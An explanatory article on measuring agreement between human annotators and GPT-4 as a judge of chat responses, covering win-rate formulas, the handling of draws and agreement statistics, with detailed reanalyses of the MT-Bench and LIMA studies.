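# Agreement between human annotators and GPT-4 as a judge of chat responses: what small human studies can establish about automatic benchmarks

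## How a human preference study is run and scored

A chat model is a large language model that answers questions and follows instructions in conversation. Most of what people ask such a model has no answer key. Two travel itineraries or two cover letters can differ and both be acceptable, so a program cannot just mark them right or wrong. The direct way to find out which of two models people prefer is to show them a response from each and ask. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described human evaluation as the gold standard for measuring these preferences but "exceptionally slow and costly", and studied the use of a strong language model as the judge instead. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads one prompt and two responses, then picks the better response or declares a draw. A judge can also read a single response and score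 it.

An automatic chat benchmark consists of a fixed set of prompts, a judge, and a rule that turns the judge's verdicts into a number, most often a win rate (the share of comparisons that a system wins against some opponent). For years the usual judge was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Such a benchmark is useful only if the judge's verdicts roughly match people's preferences. Researchers check this by collecting human verdicts on a sample of comparisons and counting how often the judge agrees. The samples are usually small, from a few dozen to a few thousand comparisons. What they can establish depends on how the study is designed and how agreement is calculated, and papers explain many of these choices only in an appendix.

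Researchers studying text generation quickly adopted language models as judges. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers presented at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with generating open-ended text. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of these papers used a model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, and 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of all the 2025 papers validated the judge against human verdicts, which is about a third of those that used one.

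Over the six years, 679 papers used a judge. Of these, 433 also collected human evaluations, and 254 compared the two, which is 37% of the papers with a judge. The other 179 papers with human evaluations reported no comparison, although in 76% of them the people and the judge had rated at least one of the same qualities. These counts are approximate because they were extracted automatically. When researchers read a sample of 90 papers themselves, they agreed with the extraction 89% of the time on whether a paper contained a validation. Papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation, in a regression that controlled for year, task and conference.

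### From prompts to verdicts

A human preference study begins with prompts. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (*Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, 2023) trained a model to criticise and revise responses, and compared versions of it on 486 prompts from three existing collections. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 2026) drew 120 comparisons from only twenty prompts in their human study. More comparisons per prompt make the result for those prompts more reliable, but only more prompts can show how the systems handle the variety of things people ask.

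Researchers next choose which systems to compare. Some compare every system with the same baseline. *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (Mouchel, Paul and colleagues, 2024) did this for several methods of training a model to argue more soundly, so each trained model got one win rate. Others compare the systems with one another, and the number of pairs then grows quickly as systems are added. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared nine sources of questions from a Supreme Court justice (eight simulators and the real transcript), which made 36 pairs for every point in a hearing. Casu and colleagues had six responses to each prompt, which would make 15 pairs, but they arranged the responses in a circle and compared each only with its two neighbours, which reduced the number to six.

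The choice of systems also affects how hard the comparisons are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The median share of draws was 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models and 21.1% among pairs of nearly equal strength. A study of close rivals will therefore contain more draws than a study that sets a strong system against a weak one, and how the researchers count them will matter more.

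An annotator who knows which company's model wrote a response may judge the company instead of the response. Blinding prevents this by hiding the systems' names from the annotator. Casu and colleagues hid the models' identities, the type of model, and the collection that each prompt came from. Chatbot Arena shows the names only after the vote.

The order of the responses can also sway both human and model judges. Casu and colleagues shuffled it separately for each annotator, so that no system benefited from always appearing first. Researchers can instead ask a model judge twice, once in each order, and Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same response wins both times. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also counts a win if a response wins one of the two comparisons and draws the other.

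Researchers must also decide whether annotators may declare a draw and how to word that option. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study of a chat model trained on only 1,000 examples, let annotators answer that neither response was significantly better. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual model, told annotators to use draws "sparingly" and split them into "both good" and "both bad". An annotator with a slight preference is more likely to call a draw under *LIMA*'s wording than under *Aya Model*'s. Draw rates from studies with different instructions are therefore hard to compare, even if the responses are of similar quality.

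Finally, researchers decide how many people judge each pair and what to do when they disagree. Jin and colleagues had five workers judge every pair on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept only the pairs on which at least three workers agreed, and used the majority's verdict. With three possible verdicts, five votes lack a majority only if they split two, two and one. Mouchel and colleagues collected three votes per pair and also discarded pairs without a majority, which happens when each annotator gives a different verdict. Both designs discard the pairs on which people were most divided. The remaining pairs are easier than the full set, so a judge probably agrees with people more often on them than it would on the whole benchmark.

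Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs on which annotators were divided. If annotators preferred opposite responses, the researchers recorded a disagreement and counted it as a draw. If some annotators declared a draw and the rest all preferred the same response, the researchers recorded that preference. Annotators also had a fourth option, "bad", and a single vote for it made the whole pair bad. Casu and colleagues scored each judge against every annotator's verdict separately, without merging the votes. Identical votes can produce different data under the three approaches, as three invented cases show.

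| Votes of three annotators | Majority, otherwise discard | Opposing votes make a draw | No merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | A | draw | two for A, one for B |
| A, draw, draw | draw | A | one for A, two draws |
| A, B, draw | discarded | draw | one of each |

In the second row, two of the three people saw no difference, yet the moot-court rule counts the pair as a win for A. In the first row, two of the three preferred A, and the same rule gives a draw. The rule is defensible, since a draw can mean "no opinion" and two opposite opinions cancel out, but a reader who assumes a majority vote will misread the results.

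Researchers can also remove an annotator. Casu and colleagues began with six and left out one, whose agreement with the others was 0.49, while the other five agreed among themselves at 0.56. Removing an annotator who agrees less with the others necessarily raises the measured agreement between people. In this study, it did not change the main result. On pairs where both the judge and the human reference picked a winner, the same judge came first whether the reference was the five annotators, all six, or the majority verdict.

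### Win rates

Let W be the number of comparisons a system wins, T the number it draws, L the number it loses, and N the total. Papers compute at least five different rates from these counts, and often call each of them the win rate. Suppose people and a judge each compare the same 100 pairs of responses. The people give the system 30 wins, 50 draws and 20 losses. The judge gives it 55 wins, 5 draws and 40 losses.

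| Rate | Formula | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | W/N | 30% | 55% |
| Half-credit | (W + T/2)/N | 55% | 57.5% |
| Draws dropped | W/(W + L) | 60% | 57.9% |
| Win or draw | (W + T)/N | 80% | 60% |
| Net | (W − L)/N | +10 points | +15 points |

The judge seems to favour the system 25 points more than people do by the strict rate, but 20 points less by the win-or-draw rate. Both gaps come almost entirely from a difference in how often people and the judge call a draw. People and the judge lean the same way, and their half-credit rates differ by only 2.5 points.

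The half-credit and net rates can each be calculated from the other, because the half-credit rate is always 50% plus half the net rate. Dropping the draws multiplies the result's distance from 50% by N/(W + L), which for the people in the example doubles a 5-point lead over 50% to 10 points. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compares three ways of treating the Chatbot Arena draws: dropping them, giving each side half a vote, and counting them against one of the two models. Including the draws reduced the smaller margins between models, so the paper treats results without draws as a best case for telling two systems apart.

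The choice can reverse a conclusion. Mouchel and colleagues compared CPO, an existing method of training a model on preferences, with their own variant, FIPO, which adds a penalty that depends on the type of fallacy. They tested each method by counting its wins, draws and losses against the same baseline model. The figures below are percentages for models built on Llama-2. The draws in the human rows are 100 minus the published wins and losses.

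| Method and source of verdicts | Wins | Draws | Losses | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, people | 50.3 | 9.4 | 40.3 | 55.0 |
| FIPO, people | 46.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 61.5 |
| CPO, GPT-4 | 52.5 | 4.0 | 43.5 | 54.5 |
| FIPO, GPT-4 | 63.5 | 3.5 | 33.0 | 65.3 |

When draws count as half a win, people and GPT-4 both put FIPO ahead of CPO, and their rates for CPO are within a point of each other. On strict wins, people put CPO ahead and GPT-4 puts FIPO ahead, but the full counts do not support that disagreement. Mouchel and colleagues made a version of this argument when they pointed to FIPO's much lower loss rate.

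The scoring rule often changes the scores but not the ranking. In the moot-court study, the best simulator had 72 wins, 31 losses and 25 draws, with 24 pairs marked bad, out of 152. Its strict rate was 47.4% and its half-credit rate 55.6%, and the nine sources ranked in nearly the same order by either measure. Zhang and colleagues kept the bad pairs in the denominator, so each one lowered a system's rate as much as a loss did. Excluding them would raise the best simulator's half-credit rate to 66%. A study that offers an option such as "both bad" therefore needs a separate rule for counting it.

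Usually, only a paper's wording shows which rate it uses. LIMA's best-known figure is that people found its responses equivalent or preferable to those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases, which is a win-or-draw rate. People therefore preferred GPT-4 in the other 57%, and LIMA's half-credit rate must be below 43% unless there were no draws. Jin and colleagues printed the half-credit formula. In their three comparisons between versions of their model, the favoured version scored 58.5%, 64.0% and 54.0% with people, and 68.8%, 70.0% and 56.9% with GPT-4. GPT-4 picked the same winner each time, by a larger margin. Fewer draws from GPT-4 would produce larger margins, since every draw pulls a half-credit rate towards 50%, but so would a stronger leaning towards the favoured version.

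### How often people and judges declare a draw

The invented example exaggerated the gap by giving people ten times as many draws as the judge, but Mouchel and colleagues did report that their annotators chose a draw more often than GPT-4. In the table above, the rates are 9% against 4% for one method and 31% against 3.5% for the other. They suggested that people find short arguments hard to rank and so settle for a draw when both address the topic. The answer options may also explain part of the gap, because annotators could call two arguments equally good or equally bad, while GPT-4's prompt offered a draw only for equally good arguments.

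Later models are similarly reluctant to call a draw. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5, a successor to GPT-4, compared 7,000 pairs of responses. The prompt explicitly allowed a draw, but the model almost always picked a winner. When it scored responses one at a time, from 0 to 100, 67% of pairs received identical scores. The researchers attributed much of this to the coarseness of the scores, since the model could tell many of the responses apart when it saw them together.

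This helps to explain the main exception, the study by Casu and colleagues, in which five of the six judges declared draws more often than the annotators. The annotators declared draws on 23% of items and the judges on 22% to 42%. These judges scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and two equal scores counted as a draw. However, separate scores do not always produce many draws. *ReFigBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, and its judge gives each attempt a final score. Equal scores were rare, while human annotators expressed no preference in about 30% of the 4,270 annotations.

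*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), a test of models that read both images and text, reports an exception to this pattern even for side-by-side comparison. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, declared draws about as often as the human annotators. The evidence that people declare draws more often than GPT-4 is therefore reasonably good for text when the judge sees both responses and answers once. It does not extend to every task, and it does not cover judges that answer in both orders, since two contradictory answers may then count as a draw.

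### Agreement on single comparisons

Two sets of verdicts can produce the same win rate while disagreeing on most of the pairs, so researchers have to compare the verdicts pair by pair to find out whether a judge makes the same choices as people. The table below does this for the 100 invented comparisons. The totals are the same as before, and the cells show one possible combination of verdicts.

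| | Judge: A | Judge: draw | Judge: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: A | 25 | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| People: draw | 27 | 3 | 20 | 50 |
| People: B | 3 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 55 | 5 | 40 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons where people and the judge give the same verdict. The matching cells hold 25, 3 and 16 of the 100 comparisons, so raw agreement is 44%, but only seven comparisons are reversals, in which people prefer one response and the judge prefers the other. Among the 48 comparisons where both picked a winner, they agree on 41, or 85%.

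Tie-discounted agreement lies between the two. Zhou and colleagues defined it as one point if two annotators agree, half a point if exactly one of them declares a draw, and zero otherwise. In the table, 44 comparisons earn a full point and 49 earn half a point, so the average is 68.5%. The half point is sensible because a draw against a preference is a milder disagreement than two opposite preferences. However, the measure also rewards declaring draws. A judge that declared a draw on every pair, without reading either response, would earn a full point on the 50 human draws and half a point on the other 50. It would score 75%, which is higher than the judge in the table, and would score at least 50% whatever the annotators chose.

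Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Its formula is (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), where expected agreement is calculated from how often people and the judge choose each option. If people choose A 30% of the time and the judge independently chooses A 55% of the time, both will choose A on 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5% of pairs. The same calculation gives 2.5% for draws and 8% for B, for a total of 27%. With observed agreement of 44%, kappa is (0.44 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

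Casu and colleagues combined the correction with the half points by using a linearly weighted kappa. They explained that without the correction, a judge could raise its score by declaring more draws than the annotators. In the invented example, the expected tie-discounted agreement is 52%, so the weighted kappa is (0.685 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.34. The judge that always declares a draw gets exactly 0, because its 75% agreement is what chance predicts for it.

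Kappa can be low even when observed agreement is high, a paradox that James (2026) describes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. Suppose a strong system meets a weak one, and two annotators each prefer the strong system on 90 of 100 pairs. If they agree on 84 pairs, raw agreement is 84%. But at those rates they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. This means that the study contains little evidence on whether the annotators can recognise the rare cases where the weak system does better, not that they were careless. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the share of each verdict.

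The original kappa compares two annotators. For larger groups, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which pools the agreement across all of them, or Krippendorff's alpha, which can also be calculated when some verdicts are missing. All of these measures also apply to human–human agreement, which is how often two people give the same verdict and is the usual standard for evaluating a judge. Among the five annotators Casu and colleagues kept, alpha was 0.47, a moderate value. In 63% of the cases where two annotators differed, one had declared a draw and the other had chosen a winner. Where both chose a winner, kappa averaged 0.68.

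Agreement between people and judges also depends on how draws are handled. In *ReFigBench*, the judge's scores matched the human choice in 72.4% of the annotations that expressed a preference. When the researchers included draws, and tried three thresholds for how close two scores must be to count as a draw, agreement fell to between 51% and 53%, with kappa between 0.25 and 0.28. Two human annotators agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person had judged. The description of this figure doesn't mention excluding draws. If the figure includes them, it should be compared with the 51% to 53%, which means the judge agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. Comparing it with the 72.4%, which would make the judge look more reliable than a second person, is fair only if it also excludes draws.

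These percentages come from samples, and another sample would give somewhat different ones. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a share p measured on n independent comparisons, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The raw agreement of 44% on 100 comparisons has a standard error of √(0.44 × 0.56/100), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 34% to 54%. Four times as many comparisons would halve the standard error. Dropping draws increases it by shrinking the sample. The people's 60% in the earlier example rests on only 50 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.9 points.

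When some comparisons score half a point, the simple formula overstates the standard error, because one half is closer to the average than 0 or 1 is. The corrected formula for a half-credit rate h replaces p(1 − p) with (W + T/4)/N − h². For the people's half-credit rate of 55%, it gives a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 5. Both formulas assume that the comparisons are independent, which is doubtful when six of them share a prompt, so Casu and colleagues estimated their errors by resampling whole prompts.

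## MT-Bench: 58 expert judges, most of them graduate students

The best-known evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for human annotators comes from the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced a set of test questions called MT-Bench. They reported that GPT-4 and people reached over 80% agreement, "the same level of agreement between humans". That figure excludes every comparison that either GPT-4 or the annotator called a draw. With draws included, GPT-4 and the annotators agreed about two thirds of the time.

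### How the researchers collected the votes

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up as a second turn. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The researchers collected responses from six models: three commercial systems (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1), LLaMA-13B, and two versions of LLaMA-13B with extra training on conversations or instructions (Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B). Six models make 15 pairs, so there were 1,200 possible comparisons for each turn.

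The 58 annotators came from more than ten universities, and Zheng and colleagues considered them experts because most were graduate students. When LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, published the votes in its *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), it went further and described the annotators as experts in the topic of each question. However, Zheng and colleagues report that each annotator judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions.

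Annotators saw two anonymous responses to the first question and voted, then did the same for the follow-up. They could skip up to five questions, and for some questions, including maths and reasoning, they could see a reference solution. The instructions were to use the draw button "sparsely". The researchers paid $20 for 20 questions, which they equated to about $35 an hour. At that rate, an annotator read four responses and voted twice in less than two minutes per question.

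The main results use 1,343 votes on the first turn and 1,325 on the second. The paper's authors also cast 345 votes on the first turn and 341 on the second, and reported those results separately. The four counts total 3,354, close to the roughly 3,300 votes in the public release, so about a fifth of the released votes are probably the authors' own.

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen annotator, or two different annotators, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They calculated this raw agreement without merging the annotators' votes.

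The GPT-4–human and human–human agreement figures cover different sets of comparisons. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, reanalysed the released votes and found that only 761 of the 2,400 comparisons had two or more human ratings. The human–human figure therefore covers less than a third of them, while the GPT-4–human figure could include any comparison with at least one human vote.

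### Position bias and the two-order rule

A judge has position bias if it favours a response because of where it appears. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues generated 80 pairs of very similar answers by asking GPT-3.5 each first-turn question twice. Each judge then compared every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30%, and favoured whichever came second on 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. GPT-4's prompt told it to avoid position bias, but this instruction seems to have made little difference. A shorter prompt that omitted both the instruction and the request for an explanation still produced 62.5% consistency, two pairs fewer out of 80.

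The test was deliberately hard, and even people could not always tell the answers apart. GPT-4 was more consistent when the responses came from different models. When it compared GPT-3.5 with another model, its consistency was 67.5% for Claude-v1, 73.8% for Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% for LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject, from 36% in the humanities and 42% in writing to 86% in maths and coding.

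Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. In a separate test on ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 attempts. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem independently first and put that solution in the prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 3 of 20.

To stop a response from winning because of its position, the researchers counted contradictory verdicts from the two orders as a draw in the agreement study. A draw from GPT-4 can therefore mean either that it judged the responses equal or that its verdict changed with the order. Annotators saw each pair only once, so their draws cannot come from a changed verdict, and a draw they share with GPT-4 may not reflect a shared opinion. Other remedies for bias have a similar drawback. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found that strict instructions to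 ignore citations made judges declare draws on pairs with a real difference in quality.

Newer judges still have position bias, though less of it. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 17 recent judges on the MT-Bench comparisons, with each pair of answers in both orders. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on a different test set. These rates aren't comparable with GPT-4's 35% in the 2023 test, because that test used nearly identical answers.

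### Three agreement rates from the same votes

Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement in two ways. The first counts every vote and treats GPT-4's contradictory verdicts as draws. First-turn agreement was then 66% between GPT-4 and people (1,343 votes) and 63% between people (721 votes). The second counts only the votes in which both sides picked a winner, which raises agreement to 85% between GPT-4 and people (859 votes) and 81% between people (479 votes).

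If the 859 votes are a subset of the 1,343, we can use the two sets of figures to work out how the disagreements split. GPT-4 and the annotators picked the same winner in 85% of the 859, or about 730 votes, and opposite winners in the other 129. They agreed on 66% of all votes, or about 886, so the remaining 156 agreements must be shared draws. That leaves 328 votes in which exactly one side declared a draw.

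The table gives the same calculation for the other results, in percentages. Because the published figures are rounded, each recalculated value could be off by about a percentage point. The Chatbot Arena row comes from a random sample of about 3,000 votes. It has no figure for agreement between humans, because only one user votes on each conversation.

| Comparison | Same winner | Both draw | One draw | Opposite winners | Raw agreement | Tie-discounted | Without draws |
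|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, GPT-4–human | 54 | 12 | 24 | 10 | 66 | 78 | 85 |
| First turn, human–human | 54 | 9 | 24 | 13 | 63 | 75 | 81 |
| Second turn, GPT-4–human | 55 | 11 | 24 | 10 | 66 | 78 | 85 |
| Second turn, human–human | 55 | 12 | 21 | 12 | 67 | 77 | 82 |
| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4–human | 55 | 9 | 28 | 8 | 64 | 78 | 87 |

The same first-turn votes thus give 66%, 78% or 85% agreement, depending on how the calculation treats draws. All three figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The 85% is how often GPT-4 and an annotator picked the same response when both had a preference, which was the case for 64% of the votes. A reader who sees only "over 80%" could easily assume that it covers all the votes. When LMSYS repeated the claim alongside the data, it did not mention that draws were excluded.

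The recount also gives rough draw rates for the annotators and GPT-4. In the first-turn human–human comparisons, about 21% of verdicts were draws. If the annotators declared draws at the same rate in the votes compared with GPT-4, GPT-4's rate was about 26%. The second-turn estimates are 22% for people and 23% for GPT-4. GPT-4 usually declares fewer draws than people when it judges a pair only once, so the two-order rule probably produced many of GPT-4's draws.

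Excluding draws can also make a judge that contradicts itself on hard comparisons look as reliable as one that gets some of them right. On first-turn votes, Claude-v1 agreed with the annotators 54% of the time and GPT-4 66% when draws counted, but both scored 85% without draws. Claude-v1 contradicted itself more often, so more of its verdicts became draws. Excluding draws left 648 of its 1,341 votes, compared with 859 of 1,343 for GPT-4.

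The method behind the benchmark's published scores also agreed less with people when draws were included. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each response separately from 1 to 10, because this is simpler and cheaper than comparing every pair. When they converted the ratings into pairwise verdicts, agreement with people on the first turn was 60% with draws and 85% without. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) presented the MT-Bench score as "proposed and validated" in the paper. That validation is weaker for separate ratings than for the two-order comparison, unless draws are left out.

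### GPT-4 compared with a second person

Zheng and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The four-point difference has a standard error of at least two points, since many comparisons share a question or an annotator. With draws included, GPT-4 leads by three points on the first turn and trails by one on the second. The votes support the claim that GPT-4 agrees with an annotator about as often as another annotator does, but not that it agrees more often. Even if it did agree more often, this could be because it usually sides with the majority.

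The paper also measured how often individual annotators agreed with the majority of annotators, and described this as the upper bound for GPT-4. On the first turn, annotators agreed with the majority 81% of the time with draws and 90% without, compared with 67% and 85% for GPT-4. But each annotator's own vote is part of the majority, which raises the human figures and makes GPT-4 look worse by comparison. If every comparison had exactly two votes, and a split counted as half an agreement, as it does in the paper, the human–human agreement rate of 63% with draws would become 63% plus half of the other 37%, or 81.5%. The 81% rate without draws would become 90.5%. The supposed upper bound is therefore almost entirely a restatement of the human–human figures. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each person only with the other annotators.

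Haldar and Hockenmaier also measured agreement with the human majority, and reported 83% for people and 67% for GPT-4. Their chance-corrected measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is more informative. It was 0.478 between people and 0.396 between people and GPT-4, so people agreed with each other more than with GPT-4, unlike in the published first-turn figures. The difference may arise because Haldar and Hockenmaier used only the 761 comparisons with several human ratings.

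The authors' own votes agreed with GPT-4 more often than the other annotators' votes did. Without draws, the authors' agreement was 92% on the first turn (201 votes) and 88% on the second, compared with 85% for the others on both turns. The authors had written the questions and may have used criteria closer to those in GPT-4's prompt, but the study cannot show whether this was the reason. The main results exclude the authors' votes, which was the cautious choice because including them would have made GPT-4 look better.

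Newer models have not done much better. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on 2,391 of the MT-Bench comparisons. When the human verdict was not a draw, the judges matched it 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which the researchers gave as the reason for this gap, cannot fully explain it, because at the one-third chance rate they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The kappas appear to include the draws that the percentages leave out. At the same chance rate, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, almost exactly what GPT-4 achieved in 2023. Disagreement among the annotators may limit these scores more than the judge's ability does.

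### Close rivals and unequal models

Agreement also depends on which models a study compares. Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair of models, excluding draws. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed about 70% of the time on pairs with similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time on pairs with the most unequal win rates. An overall figure averages these rates, weighted by the number of votes on each pair. Researchers could therefore raise a judge's overall agreement by adding a weak model to the study, without improving the judge.

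The six models in MT-Bench differed widely in quality. On the benchmark's ten-point scale, GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 7.94 and Vicuna-13B 6.39, but Alpaca-13B scored only 4.53 and LLaMA-13B 2.61. Nine of the 15 pairs include Alpaca-13B, LLaMA-13B or both. LLaMA-13B had no training in following instructions and often repeated itself or failed to answer the question, so telling it apart from GPT-4 is an easy test for a judge.

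Developers mostly use a benchmark to compare a new model with its close competitors, or two versions of the same model. The 70% is more relevant to these comparisons than the 85%, and a judge that picked winners at random would score 50%. Even the 70% is optimistic, because it excludes draws and GPT-4's contradictory verdicts, which are both more common between close competitors.

People probably agree less about close pairs too. The paper does not break down agreement between humans in the same way, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 does better or worse than a second annotator on these pairs. The 85% and 81% figures cover the whole mix of models, and they could differ partly because the comparisons with several human votes were slightly easier or harder than the rest.

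GPT-4 was also one of the six models, so it judged its own responses in a third of the pairs. Excluding draws, its win rate was about 10% higher when it judged than when people did. Claude-v1's win rate was 25% higher when it judged itself, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to establish whether models prefer their own responses. They noted that a controlled test would be difficult, because rewriting a response in another model's style may also change its quality.

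### Annotators who saw GPT-4's judgment

When an annotator's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the website displayed GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable, so the annotators did not work entirely independently of GPT-4. The annotator could call it reasonable and keep the vote, call it reasonable and ask to change the vote, or call it wrong. Annotators found the judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

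Zheng and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's judgments may help people make better ones. An annotator who had spent less than two minutes on a question may well have missed something that GPT-4 pointed out. However, the study had no control group, so nobody saw an argument against a vote that agreed with GPT-4 or an equally fluent explanation of the opposite verdict. The 34% could reflect good arguments or a readiness to defer to any confident explanation.

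This procedure affects how to read the agreement figures because the paper does not state whether it recorded the votes before or after any changes. Its appendix on data collection describes the three buttons but not what happened to a vote when someone chose to change it. If the recorded votes are the original ones, then 66% is the agreement before annotators saw GPT-4's view of that comparison, and counting the changes would have raised it to about 78%. If the recorded votes include the changes, the original agreement was only about 48%. Both estimates assume that everyone who changed a vote adopted GPT-4's verdict, and that the website showed the same verdicts used in the later analysis. In the second case, the original human–human agreement would probably have been lower too, because the changes moved annotators towards the same verdict.

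GPT-4's explanations could have influenced even the original votes. Annotators cast about 46 votes each on average, and GPT-4 disagreed with roughly a third of them, so a typical annotator would have read about 15 explanations. An annotator who learned from the early ones that GPT-4 valued detail might have given detail more weight in later votes. The researchers could have avoided this by showing the explanations only after an annotator had finished all the questions.

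## LIMA: fifty shared examples, with the authors among the annotators

The LIMA study checked agreement on 50 comparisons, far fewer than MT-Bench used, with crowd workers, the paper's authors and GPT-4 all judging the same ones. Zhou and colleagues found similar agreement scores for every pairing of annotators and placed GPT-4 "on-par in agreement with human annotators". Fifty comparisons are too few to establish this, though it may be true.

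### The 43% headline

Developers often train a chat model first on example conversations and then on human preferences, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for the second step. Zhou and colleagues suspected that a model learns almost all its knowledge before either step, and that the later training mainly teaches style and format. If so, a few good examples should be enough. They trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, without RLHF, and called the result LIMA.

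They then compared LIMA with five systems on 300 prompts. Alpaca 65B was the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. The others were commercial models: DaVinci003 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Bard from Google, and Claude from Anthropic. Crowd workers saw a prompt and two unnamed responses in random order, and imagined that they had asked the question themselves. They could choose either response as significantly better or answer that neither was. GPT-4 judged the same pairs with the same instructions.

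The table gives the results as percentages from LIMA's side. The last two columns are recalculated from the published wins, draws and losses.

| Opponent and source of verdicts | Wins | Draws | Losses | Win or draw | Half-credit | Draws dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, people | 18 | 25 | 57 | 43 | 30.5 | 24 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 as judge | 19 | 15 | 66 | 34 | 26.5 | 22 |
| Claude, people | 24 | 22 | 54 | 46 | 35.0 | 31 |
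| Claude, GPT-4 as judge | 14 | 23 | 63 | 37 | 25.5 | 18 |
| Bard, people | 33 | 25 | 42 | 58 | 45.5 | 44 |
| Bard, GPT-4 as judge | 27 | 26 | 47 | 53 | 40.0 | 36 |
| DaVinci003, people | 44 | 21 | 35 | 65 | 54.5 | 56 |
| DaVinci003, GPT-4 as judge | 54 | 23 | 23 | 77 | 65.5 | 70 |
| Alpaca, people | 53 | 21 | 26 | 74 | 63.5 | 67 |
| Alpaca, GPT-4 as judge | 64 | 19 | 17 | 83 | 73.5 | 79 |

The paper's abstract says LIMA's responses were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, a figure that includes every draw. Annotators preferred LIMA's response in 18% of cases, and counting each draw as half a win gives 30.5%. "Equivalent" also overstates what a draw meant, because an annotator who slightly preferred GPT-4's response had to call it a draw by answering that neither was significantly better.

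People preferred Bard's responses to LIMA's more often than the reverse, by 42% to 33%. LIMA's 58% against Bard could be misread as a lead because it also includes cases where the two responses were judged equivalent. By the same rule, Bard's figure is 67%.

*MetaAI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, made both objections to the headline and estimated LIMA's win rates without draws. It assumed that preferences follow a bell curve and that people declare a draw when their preference is weak, which divides the draws between the two systems according to how the other verdicts lean. LIMA would then win 29% of comparisons with GPT-4, 45% with Bard and 54% with DaVinci003. All five of the critique's estimates are within two percentage points of the half-credit rates.

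### Where people and GPT-4 differed

GPT-4 and the crowd workers favoured the same side in all five comparisons, which supports the paper's statement that GPT-4 "largely exhibits the same trends". But GPT-4's margins were always larger. LIMA's half-credit rate against DaVinci003 was 54.5% when the crowd workers judged and 65.5% when GPT-4 did. If each of the 300 prompts received one verdict, both rates have a standard error of about 2.5 points, and chance is unlikely to produce an 11-point gap. The gaps of 9.5 points for Claude and 10 points for Alpaca are also too large to attribute to chance, but the gaps in the comparisons with Bard and GPT-4 are not.

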